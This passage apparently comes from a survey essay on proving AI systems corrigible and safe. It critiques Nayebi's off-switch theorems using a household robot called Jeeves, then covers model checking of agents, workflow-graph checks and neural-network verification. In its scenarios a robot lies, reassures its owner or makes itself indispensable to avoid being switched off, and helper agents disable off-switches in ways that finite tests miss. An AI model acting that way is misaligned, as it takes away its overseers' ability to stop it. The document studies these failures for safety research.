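The bound is looser than it needs to be. Nayebi measures the planner error against the true score, so the margins alone give a bound of 2.33 × 0.01, or about 2%, without using the model error. However, engineers can't measure a robot against a true score that nobody has written down. If they measure the planner error against the learned score, the same reasoning gives 2.33 × (0.01 + 2 × 0.01), or about 7%.

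A more serious problem is how engineers would establish the model error. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. Suppose the learned score is exactly right in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely situations and wrong by 10 points in the remaining one. Its mean-squared error is only 0.01, but its largest error is 10, which puts the bound far above 100%.

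The design would also be tiresome to use. Because waiting always scores higher than acting, Jeeves would ask for permission before every action, even picking up a cup. The owner can switch it off only when it asks, so "stop" has no effect between questions. If one action is vacuuming the hall, the owner has to wait until the hall is finished. Limiting each action to one second would shorten the wait, but the owner would have to answer 3,600 questions an hour. Making the robot always ask doesn't require a learned utility, because a few lines of ordinary code between layers 5 and 6 of ACE could hold back each task until the owner agrees. The utility adds a further safeguard, because a robot that maximises the score has no incentive to get round that code.

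### The vigilant owner

Asking for permission protects the owner only if the owner answers sensibly. Nayebi gives an example in which the action is worth −2, switching the robot off is worth −1, and the owner approves everything. The robot follows every rule, and the result is always −2.

To prove that the robot is beneficial, Nayebi uses shutdown instructability, the definition outlined earlier from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). It requires that the machine be obedient, that the person be vigilant, and that shutdown do no harm. The third condition, which Carey and Everitt call caution, deals with an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose Jeeves takes over the father's medicines and keeps the only record of the doses. The owner might then be fully vigilant and still never switch Jeeves off, because doing so would be worse than putting up with it.

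In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, which rules out deceiving or distracting them. Nayebi assumes the human is vigilant, but real overseers may not be. Obedience also depends partly on the assumption that the switch physically works.

Under these assumptions, the single-step result is reasonably strong. If the task is worth 0.5 on average when the robot complies and at worst −1 when it doesn't, a 12% chance of failure gives an expected value of at least 0.88 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 1 = 0.32.

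The truthfulness utility does less to keep the owner informed than its name suggests. It applies only to statements in a simple logical language where every sentence is definitely true or false, which excludes most of what Jeeves would say about dinner being nearly ready. The robot also gets the maximum score for saying nothing. In the last step of the proof, the robot takes the true messages with the least impact and chooses the one whose effect on the owner's answer best serves the task. If several messages tie for least impact, Jeeves can say that the hall is almost done and leave out that the bedroom and study come next.

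In the published version, Nayebi argues that the low-impact utility blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. One proposed addition to that utility is meant to penalise any change the robot causes in the probability of a shutdown. But the formula uses the highest probability of shutdown under any possible behaviour of the robot's surroundings, including its owner. It therefore measures whether the owner could switch the robot off, which doesn't change when the robot reassures the owner. The temporal-logic check that a stop request remains possible has the same gap.

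### Many decisions

A household robot makes thousands of decisions, and an early one can affect all the later ones. Nayebi's multi-step theorem extends the game to *T* rounds and lets the robot start helpers. Each round's score counts γ times as much as the previous round's, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

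Breaking a rule now might pay off later, so the proof requires each of the three margins to exceed the most that all later rounds could contribute:

margin > 2*S*γ / (1 − γ)

*S* is the largest possible size of one round's score, which is the sum of the weights when *B* = 1. In the example, *S* is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so the condition becomes 40γ < 1 − γ, which means γ must be below 1/41. A point in the next round would be worth less than 0.025 points now. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, commonly uses discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99.

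Other weights help only a little. When *c* = −1, no choice of weights works unless γ is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Nayebi's appendix claims that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3, because raising a weight increases its own margin faster than it increases the right-hand side. But the weights have to stay in order, so raising one means raising those above it, and all of them count towards *S*. The low-impact margin can never exceed α₄, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and so at most a quarter of their sum. This alone requires γ to be below 1/9, and the other two margins lower the limit to 1/11.

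For larger discount factors, Nayebi recommends capping the scores (reward clipping). This can't work when γ is 1/2 or more. If every score lies between −*R* and *R*, two scores differ by at most 2*R*, so the margin is at most 2*R*. But the margin must exceed the right-hand side, which is at least 2*R* for these values of γ.

Even where the condition holds, the bound on failure quickly becomes useless as the number of rounds grows. It is proportional to 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. Since γ is below 1/11, each extra round multiplies the bound by more than about 11. With the example's weights, γ = 0.02 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 58% for one round and over 2,900% for two. A bound of 12% for ten rounds would require errors of about 10⁻¹⁸.

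One step in the July 2025 proof is also wrong as written. The proof derives an inequality containing *P* × margin − later effects, where *P* is the probability of a violation in a given round. It then replaces that expression with *P* × (margin − later effects), which is larger whenever *P* is below 1. The error seems easy to fix, because the two policies being compared differ only when a violation occurs, so the later effects should have been multiplied by *P* from the start.

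The theorem's condition for benefit to the human can't be fixed as easily. It requires the total error to be at most a positive number times (*g* − *B*), where *g* is the lowest expected value of the task while the robot complies and *B* is the highest value the task can have. Since *g* can't be greater than *B*, this limit is never above zero. The theorem therefore guarantees a benefit only if the robot makes no errors and always achieves the best possible result.

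Nayebi also tracks the gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the robot complies in all *T* rounds, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For ten rounds and a level of 0.9, this bound is 96%.

The published version states the multi-step theorem with the same conditions and bounds but omits the proofs, which are in the longer paper. There appears to be no published correction.

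Some of the trouble may come from the method of proof, but the design itself also seems to have a problem. Jeeves earns 7 points for deference in every round in which it waits. Nayebi doesn't specify the deference score after a shutdown, though the definition gives 0 in every case it doesn't list. If the score is 0, Jeeves loses 7 points in each remaining round after it is switched off. If a single lie would persuade the owner to leave it on, Jeeves would lose 8 points by lying, because its truthfulness score would fall from +4 to −4. But with γ = 0.9 and many rounds to come, staying on would earn it about 63 points for deference alone, so it would lie to keep earning them.

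Giving a switched-off robot the same safety scores as an obedient one, much as utility indifference does, would remove this incentive and allow a better proof. A robot that always complied would have the highest possible safety score in every round, so it could gain from breaking a rule only through the task. With the example's weights, the robot loses at least 3 points immediately for a violation and could gain at most 2α₅/(1 − γ) from the task. At γ = 0.99, reducing the task's weight, α₅, from 1 to 0.01 lowers that maximum to 2 points, so complying is better. This argument isn't in Nayebi's paper, and it still assumes that the robot always has a harmless option and that the switch works.

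Nayebi assumes that each helper inherits the five utilities unchanged, so helpers' corrigibility is built into the definition of starting one rather than proved. Checking each helper individually may not be enough. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group when they respond strategically to one another.

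### Why no program can check every agent

Nayebi's undecidability result concerns agents whose utilities an attacker may have overwritten. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and does something forbidden if the program finishes. A checker that could tell whether any given agent will ever do something forbidden would therefore solve the halting problem.

For example, suppose someone modifies Jeeves to search through the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and to disable its off switch if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or refuted it since it was posed in 1742. A checker would have to prove the conjecture before it could declare this robot safe. Someone who watched the robot for long enough would see it misbehave if it were ever going to, but no amount of watching could show that it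 never will. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that rely on oversight methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge.

Proofs about particular agents are still possible. The theorem rules out a single program that gives the right answer for every agent, but a five-step search was enough to check the five-state robot. Designers can choose to build only agents that a checker can verify, though the checker will reject some harmless ones. It would reject a modified Jeeves that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, but this would be no real loss to its owner. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot with a fixed amount of memory in a finite formal model of a house, because it has only finitely many states, though there may be far too many to search.

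Nayebi mentions that agents could be restricted to a kind that a program can check, but thinks developers would be unlikely to accept this. The published version adds that the five utilities already amount to such a restriction. The paper then turns to checks that cover a limited number of steps.

### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi claims that a randomised program can efficiently decide whether an agent has exactly zero probability of violating corrigibility within a set number of steps. The proposed test runs the agent repeatedly in a simulation and adds random noise to protect privacy. It declares the agent safe if the average violation rate is below one in four, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass.

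More runs and a stricter threshold would catch that agent, but they can't establish a probability of exactly zero. Suppose an agent receives a logical formula with 50 yes-or-no variables, guesses a value for each one at random, and disables its off switch if the guesses make the formula true. The agent misbehaves in about one run in 10¹⁵ if exactly one combination works, and never if none does. To tell these two cases apart, a checker has to determine whether the formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and an efficient randomised method for it would solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Nayebi's claim, as worded, implies that such a method exists, so it is almost certainly false. It is still unchanged in the published version.

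A weaker claim would be correct, namely that a program can efficiently distinguish agents that never misbehave from those that misbehave in, say, at least one run in a thousand. This is statistical testing, and it has the limits already described for the 3,000 trials of the stop command. Here, though, somebody also has to build a simulation, including a simulated owner, to run the agents in.

The short horizon also conflicts with the definition of corrigibility being tested, which requires every helper to remain corrigible in all future rounds. If Jeeves starts a helper in the third round that will disable a switch a year later, Jeeves violates the definition in the third round, but a test of 100 rounds would miss it.

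Nayebi adds that the check can be a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only whether the agent is safe, so that a company could keep its neural network secret. But in the proof, the company sends no messages and the checker runs the test itself, so the checker needs a copy of the agent or has to trust whoever runs it.

### From the game to a language model

All these theorems concern an agent that at least approximately maximises a numerical score. An ACE agent has no such score, so someone would have to build the five utilities, connect them to the choice of actions, and show that the language model chooses according to them.

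In July 2025, Nayebi thought developers could do much of this with existing tools. They could measure deference by the probability that the language model gives to a token meaning "stop", and truthfulness with question sets such as TruthfulQA, which covers things people often get wrong. In the abstract, Nayebi called the design the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility, and by the November 2025 revision, the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". In the version published in February, Nayebi dropped the list of measurements and wrote that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

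The more modest description fits the evidence better. A good score on test questions shows that the language model's answers to similar questions are usually truthful. But even the single-step bound requires a limit on the error in every possible history, which a finite set of questions cannot establish.

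## Model checking the layer that makes decisions

Nayebi's theorems describe an agent that nobody has built. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues developed their method at the University of Liverpool. They start from a program that already runs and keep the part that needs a proof as small as possible.

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) divides a typical autonomous machine into three layers. The bottom layer consists of motors and sensors, which engineers test in the real world. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an aircraft's autopilot, which engineers analyse with mathematics and simulation. The top layer is a small agent that makes the high-level choices. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent has nothing to do until the destination changes or something goes wrong.

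The top layer rarely needs exact measurements. In the satellites described below, a separate program reads the fuel pressure and passes on only the conclusion that a thruster is broken. If the top layer's choices depend on a few yes-or-no facts like this one, it may have few enough states for a model checker to search.

### One cycle of the agent

The top layer is a belief-desire-intention agent, and its program consists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is just an entry in a list of facts, and it may be false. An intention is a goal for which the agent has selected a plan. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a programming language called Gwendolen, in which each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A plan for Jeeves might look like this:

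new belief *stop* : believes *working* ← cut the motors, add the belief *off*

Suppose Jeeves is vacuuming the hall when its owner says "stop". The program then goes through one cycle:

1. Perceive: the speech software reports a stop request.
2. Update beliefs: the program adds *stop* to its list.
3. Select a plan: the new belief triggers the plan above, and the condition holds because *working* is on the list.
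4. Act: the program cuts the motors and adds *off* to the list.

To state properties of such a program, Dennis and colleagues add new operators to temporal logic. B *p* means that the agent believes *p*, A *p* that its last action was *p*, and I *p* that it intends *p*. For Jeeves, one property would be:

G(B stop → F B off)

Whenever Jeeves believes that its owner has asked it to stop, it will eventually believe that it is off. Their language cannot express deadlines, so the two-second limit has to be left out.

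The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's own program instead of a separate description of it. It can return to any earlier point in a run and try a different continuation. Whenever the program reads its inputs, the checker tries every combination that the researchers have allowed. If Jeeves can receive three yes-or-no inputs (a stop request, a waiting task and a low battery), each reading leads to eight continuations. In a test on a car, the checker tried the seemingly absurd combination of a driver braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor might well report.

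### Satellites, cars and aircraft

A satellite in low orbit is in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with many problems alone. Dennis and colleagues had already written and tested an agent that moves a satellite into formation and switches to a spare fuel line if one breaks. They hadn't designed the code with verification in mind. These are some of the properties they then checked on a laptop:

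| Property | Failures allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite comes to believe it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| It comes to believe this, or believes a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| It comes to believe this despite a broken fuel line | One thruster | 2,890 | 7 min |
| The lead agent comes to believe that four satellites are in line | None | 1,381 | 18 min |
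| The lead agent moves them from a square to a line | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

Each result depends on stated assumptions, for example that the control software always produces a working route when the agent asks for one.

The checker found errors that earlier tests had missed, even though those tests included simulated hardware faults and people physically pushing the test satellites off course. The program had no suitable plan if a thruster broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for both cases. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug from the satellite work, in which the satellite could try to go to two places at once if an order to move arrived while it was recovering from a broken fuel line.

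The same method worked on a program for adaptive cruise control, which drives at the speed limit unless the car in front is too close. Dennis and colleagues proved:

G(A accelerate → B safe)

The program accelerates only when it believes that the car is a safe distance from the one in front. A second version, which also changes lanes, was proved to move left or right only when it believes that side is safe.

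Fisher and colleagues translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air into formulas and proved that their agent for unmanned aircraft obeys them in a simulated airspace. The agent turns right when another aircraft approaches head-on, turns right near an aerodrome only if told to, and taxis only if it believes it has clearance. Neither paper gives state counts or running times for the car or the aircraft.

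The first two rules can conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on during a routine turn near an aerodrome, one formula requires the agent to believe it is heading right and the other forbids this. Both proofs can be correct only if the agent never has all the relevant beliefs at once, perhaps because it abandons the routine turn as soon as it sees the other aircraft. Fisher and colleagues note that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules.

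### What the proof covers

These proofs show that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs, but not that its beliefs are true or that its decisions turn out well. Conventional verification would try to prove G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues prove G B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They argue that nobody has an exact formal model of the real world, so a proof about outcomes would depend on assumptions that are hard to find in the model's code.

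Further assumptions can turn a result about beliefs into a result about the world. In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still.

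The assumption about the robot's position is strong because the program adds the belief that the robot has reached a square before it sends the command to move there. The plan for Jeeves also adds a belief too readily. It adds *off* without checking the motors, so the proof would still succeed if a faulty relay kept them running.

In the cruise-control program, the belief *safe* comes from a formula for stopping distances, which Dennis and colleagues took from earlier research. Suppose the car behind has speed *v*, maximum acceleration *A*, minimum braking *b* and reaction time ε. In the worst case, it accelerates until the reaction time is over and only then brakes, so the distance it needs to stop is:

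*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

The version printed in their paper omits the term ε*v*. At 30 metres per second, with *A* = 2, *b* = 4 and a reaction time of half a second, the omission makes the safe gap 22.5 metres too short. This may be only a copying error. But if the software contained the same error, the model checker would still have confirmed that the car accelerates only when it believes it is safe.

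The wording of a belief property also matters. The cruise-control program accelerates only if it believes that it is safe, so without any information it would never accelerate. Fisher and colleagues also propose a rule that an agent must never intend anything it believes will lead to something bad. An agent with no beliefs about consequences would satisfy this rule whatever it did, which is another case of vacuous truth.

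Fisher and colleagues defend their focus on decisions by comparing the agent with a human pilot. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe and don't investigate the pilot's intentions. With a belief-desire-intention agent, they could examine the intentions in detail. They could also distinguish an agent that caused harm because its information was wrong from one that went ahead despite having information about the danger.

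This is useful for corrigibility because resisting shutdown is partly a matter of intention. A checker could prove G ¬I mute, which means no combination of inputs ever leads Jeeves to intend to switch off its microphone. If the agent has only the plans its programmers wrote, it also can't invent a new way to avoid being stopped. However, a plan called "reassure the owner" could make a stop request less likely, even though the agent never intended to prevent one.

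### A separate ethical layer

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, come closer to ACE's idea of an ethical layer on top. Their robot's ordinary controller breaks a goal, such as fetching a beer, into tasks and then into movements. A separate ethical layer monitors and adjusts what the controller does.

The ethical layer contains a simulator that predicts the consequences of possible actions, including how a nearby person will move. A planner suggests further actions when doing nothing might let someone come to harm. A small belief-desire-intention program then chooses among the options, and a recorder logs the process so people can inspect it later. Earlier designs such as Arkin's governor could only block actions that another part of the machine proposed.

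Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a simple code of ethics, though they don't consider the laws adequate for real use. They tested their design on real robots and used Agent Java PathFinder to verify that the decision program obeys the laws. They describe their design as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.

The proof covers only what happens after the simulator has made its predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a child will stop at the kerb, the decision program may choose an action that would be right if the child did stop.

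Proving that a robot is ethical also doesn't show that it is corrigible. Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey people unless this would break the first, which forbids it to let a person come to harm through inaction. If the owner calls "stop" while Jeeves is helping the father out of the bath, these laws require Jeeves to ignore the order. A proof that Jeeves obeys them would therefore confirm that it sometimes refuses to shut down.

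ACE's ethical layer would be much harder to verify. It relies on a language model instead of a small program with explicit rules, so these tools can't check it.

### Why the agent has to stay small

The satellites' decisions were fairly simple, but one check still took more than an hour. The number of states rose from 33 to 16,609, mainly because thrusters could break. Computer scientists call this rapid growth state explosion. When Dennis and colleagues tried to prove that the satellite would recover from a failure in any of its three thrusters, the problem became too large, so they allowed only one to fail.

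Running the real program slows the search further. In the published results, the checker took about 0.15 to 1.2 seconds per state. At that rate, a million states would take between two days and two weeks. Newer computers would be faster, but a few more inputs could cancel out the gain.

Fisher told Muehlhauser in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* that the rules in such an agent stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but methods of proof "do not scale so well", so he wants to keep the agent as small as possible. When Muehlhauser asked about systems with 100,000 rules, Fisher hoped that a good logical language could reduce the number to 1,000 or even 100.

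Fisher is probably right that a single rule remains readable however many others there are. The satellite that tried to go to two places at once had readable plans too, but its programmers overlooked how those plans would interact. People can easily miss such interactions in a large set of rules, which is also where a proof takes longest.

The approach is still in use. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) relies on the same model checker. But the approach requires people to write down the agent's decisions as rules, and recent agents use language models largely to avoid that work.

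### Treating the language model as a component that may output anything

A language model has no list of plans to inspect, and there are too many possible messages to search. A verifier can still prove some properties of the software around it by representing the language model in the formal model as a component that may produce any of its possible outputs at any time. Dennis and colleagues treat the outside world the same way, letting the checker try every combination of inputs.

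Let *M* be the real agent and *M*\* the version with an unrestricted component. Every run of *M* is also a run of *M*\*, because whatever the language model outputs is one of the outputs allowed in *M*\*. So if every run of *M*\* meets the specification, every run of *M* does too.

For example, the language model in Jeeves could propose tasks while a small program decides whether to start them. A proof that the program never starts a task after a stop request would hold whatever the language model proposes, even if an attacker took over the language model or the manufacturer replaced it with a new version. This arrangement fits Fisher's design, in which separate modules produce plans and the agent chooses among them.

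The method can prove that an agent will never do something prohibited, but not that it will eventually achieve a goal. For example, an unrestricted language model might never propose cleaning the kitchen, so no proof could show that the kitchen will eventually be clean. The method can also raise false alarms about behaviour the real language model would never produce.

The program that makes the decision sees only a label such as "tidy the kitchen", so the proof doesn't establish that the actions under this label are harmless. In the satellite study, Dennis and colleagues assumed that inputs change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. But a language model may take several seconds to answer, and the owner can say "stop" in the meantime. The program therefore has to check for a stop request after the model's proposal arrives, immediately before it starts the task.

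### Checking workflow graphs

Many developers already restrict what a language model can do next by building the agent as a workflow graph, in which nodes are steps and arrows show which step may follow which. One node might have the language model classify an email, another might send a reply, and a third might wait for a person's approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads such graphs directly from four popular programming frameworks, so developers don't have to write a separate formal model.

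Agentproof assumes that the language model might choose any available arrow. It runs six basic checks, and when one fails it can print a path that shows the problem. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The tool reports the path from the start of the workflow to the drafting step, where the work stops.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows.

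| Check | Failures found |
|---|---|
| The workflow can reach each of its exits | 1 |
| Every step it can reach has a way to an exit | The same workflow, which loops for ever |
| No step except an exit is a dead end | 2 |
| Every arrow out of a branching step has a condition | 1 |
| Every step that uses a tool names the tool | 1 |
| At least one step involves a person | 10 |

Five of the 18 workflows had structural defects, and ten broke the rule that a person must be involved. These figures don't show how common such problems are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included defects. Some of the ten may not have needed a person, because their tasks carried little risk.

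The basic checks took about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. The test workflows had between 5 and 12 nodes. Agentproof is much faster than the satellite checks partly because it leaves out nearly everything that happens inside a step, including the agent's beliefs, the text of its messages and what it asks a tool to do. A "send email" node is therefore the same whether the message goes to the owner's sister or to a thief.

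The check for human involvement is especially weak. It only requires a human step somewhere in the graph, even if the agent can reach the payment tool without passing through it. A stronger, optional check removes all the human steps and then looks for a remaining path from the start to any sensitive tool. If there is none, the agent must pass through a human step before it first uses such a tool. But it could then use the tool repeatedly without another human step. A graph would also pass this check if it led to the payment whether the person answered yes or no.

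For workflows built with LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It therefore misses a step called "manager approval" and would presumably count one called "humanise text" as a human step. Xavier and colleagues plan to replace this method with one that looks for points where the workflow pauses.

### Rules about order

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. It turns each rule into a small automaton (a machine with a few states that change as events happen) and explores every combination of workflow step and automaton state. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 such rules and also tested them on 180 random runs. Searching the graphs revealed a missing human review that the random runs did not, because none of them took the faulty path.

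One of their examples is meant to require approval for new software:

deploy → F approve

As written, the rule requires approval after the software has gone live. The automaton is weaker still, because the paper defines it to report a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval. An agent that deploys once and never gets approval therefore satisfies the rule. A stop command written this way would have the same fault. The automaton would report nothing if the owner said "stop" once and Jeeves ignored it, but it would report a violation if the owner said "stop" twice in quick succession, even if Jeeves was about to switch off.

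A version with a step limit can avoid part of this problem, but the rule language can't directly require that approval come first. Developers could use the optional check for human steps instead. Xavier and colleagues designed the language and wrote all 15 rules, and they acknowledge that this made them unlikely to propose rules the language couldn't express.

Some other tools have less evidence to support them. Dantas and colleagues place the study of AgentVerify among the 12 in their review with a high risk of bias. These are preprints and early work with problems such as narrow tests, claims without figures, or evaluations judged by a language model.

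### Plans made up during operation

A check on a workflow graph is most informative when the graph rules out many behaviors. ACE's six layers would make a very small graph, and a model checker could quickly prove that no command reaches the motors without passing through layer 5. It could also determine whether the code lets the top layer write directly to the others or only to layer 2, since the design is inconsistent on this. It couldn't determine whether layer 3 accurately passes on an order to halt.

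Many agents have no fixed workflow. A language model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it decides the task is finished. The graph of such an agent has one central node with arrows to every tool and back, so it allows the agent to use the tools in any order. A checker can prove that the agent never uses a tool missing from the graph, but it can't prove that the agent asks for approval before paying, because the graph also allows it to pay first. If one of the tools runs scripts that the language model writes, even the list of tools doesn't limit what the agent can do.

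Some frameworks also let an agent change its workflow while running, for example by adding another agent to the team. A proof about the old workflow graph doesn't apply to the new one. Xavier and colleagues suggest either forbidding such changes or checking the graph again after each one. Rechecking should rarely be too slow, since their basic checks take a fraction of a second.

The same idea could extend to plans. Before Jeeves starts cooking dinner, its language model could write the whole plan as a graph, and the checker could reject any plan that uses the oven without a step for switching it off. This works only if the software prevents Jeeves from departing from the approved plan. If the fish turns out to be frozen, the language model has to write a new plan, which needs another check while the oven is already on. If the language model instead chooses each step only after seeing the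 result of the last, there is no complete plan to check in advance, so the software has to check each action just before it happens.

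## Proving facts about the neural network inside a layer

A neural-network verifier examines the network itself, whereas a model checker can prove things about the software around a language model by assuming that the model may output anything. The verifier takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the region leads to an acceptable output, or to find one that doesn't. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can't cover them all.

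### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network sets Jeeves's speed from two sensor readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units of a very common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

speed = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The specification is that the speed never exceeds 2.5.

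The simplest method, bound propagation, carries ranges forward through the network. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2, as does *h*₂, so the speed lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too loose to prove the specification. It allows for *h*₁ and *h*₂ both being 2 at once, which is impossible because *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1 and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is −1.

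A better version replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For *z* between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives:

speed ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)/2 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2)/2 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The lines keep track of the inputs, so *x*₂ cancels out. The bound improves from 4 to 3, which is still not enough.

Case splitting finishes the proof. Each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), so there are four cases.

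| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Speed | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The speed never exceeds 2, so the specification holds. If the limit had been 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample, such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, where the speed is 2.

Most of the best verifiers combine the two methods. They compute bounds first. If the bounds are too loose, they split on one unit or halve the input region, then compute new bounds for each part.

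### Why the problem is hard

A network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it. But an efficient method for finding violations in every network would also solve the satisfiability problem, which probably has no efficient solution.

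Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and each variable becomes an input that is 0 for false or 1 for true. For a clause whose three parts have the values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the network computes:

1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

The network computes 1 for each clause if any part of it is true and 0 otherwise, then adds up the results. With *n* clauses, the total can reach *n* only if some choice of inputs makes every clause true, so a verifier that can determine whether the total can reach *n* can also determine whether the formula can be true.

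The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof has to exclude. The step meant to do this doesn't work as printed. It requires max(0, ε − *x*) + max(0, *x* − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but this is true for every *x* from 0 to 1, so setting every variable to ½ would satisfy any formula. The theorem itself is correct, and the proof is easily repaired by requiring *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) to equal 0, which happens only when *x* is 0 or 1.

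NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive, the unit is always on and needs no split. In experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

### Collision avoidance for drones

They tested their tool on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The prototype replaced it with 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

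Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also proved, for 41 networks, that the score for carrying on stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing, and the attempts on the other four networks ran out of time. They also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

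One rule failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided afterwards that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. They also didn't prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move. They conceded that the tool's soundness was not guaranteed, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

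The competition has also grown, from eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%). The runner-up, which two developers built in two months using an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

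These percentages depend on which problems people submit. Some teams remove the easy ones, and one set consists partly of problems that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems in that set.

The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A new tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

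### How large the networks are

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a region of sentence vectors gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes slightly |
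| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The figure for VGG-16 overstates the tools' power, because there are only 18 problems for this network and some of them change only one pixel.

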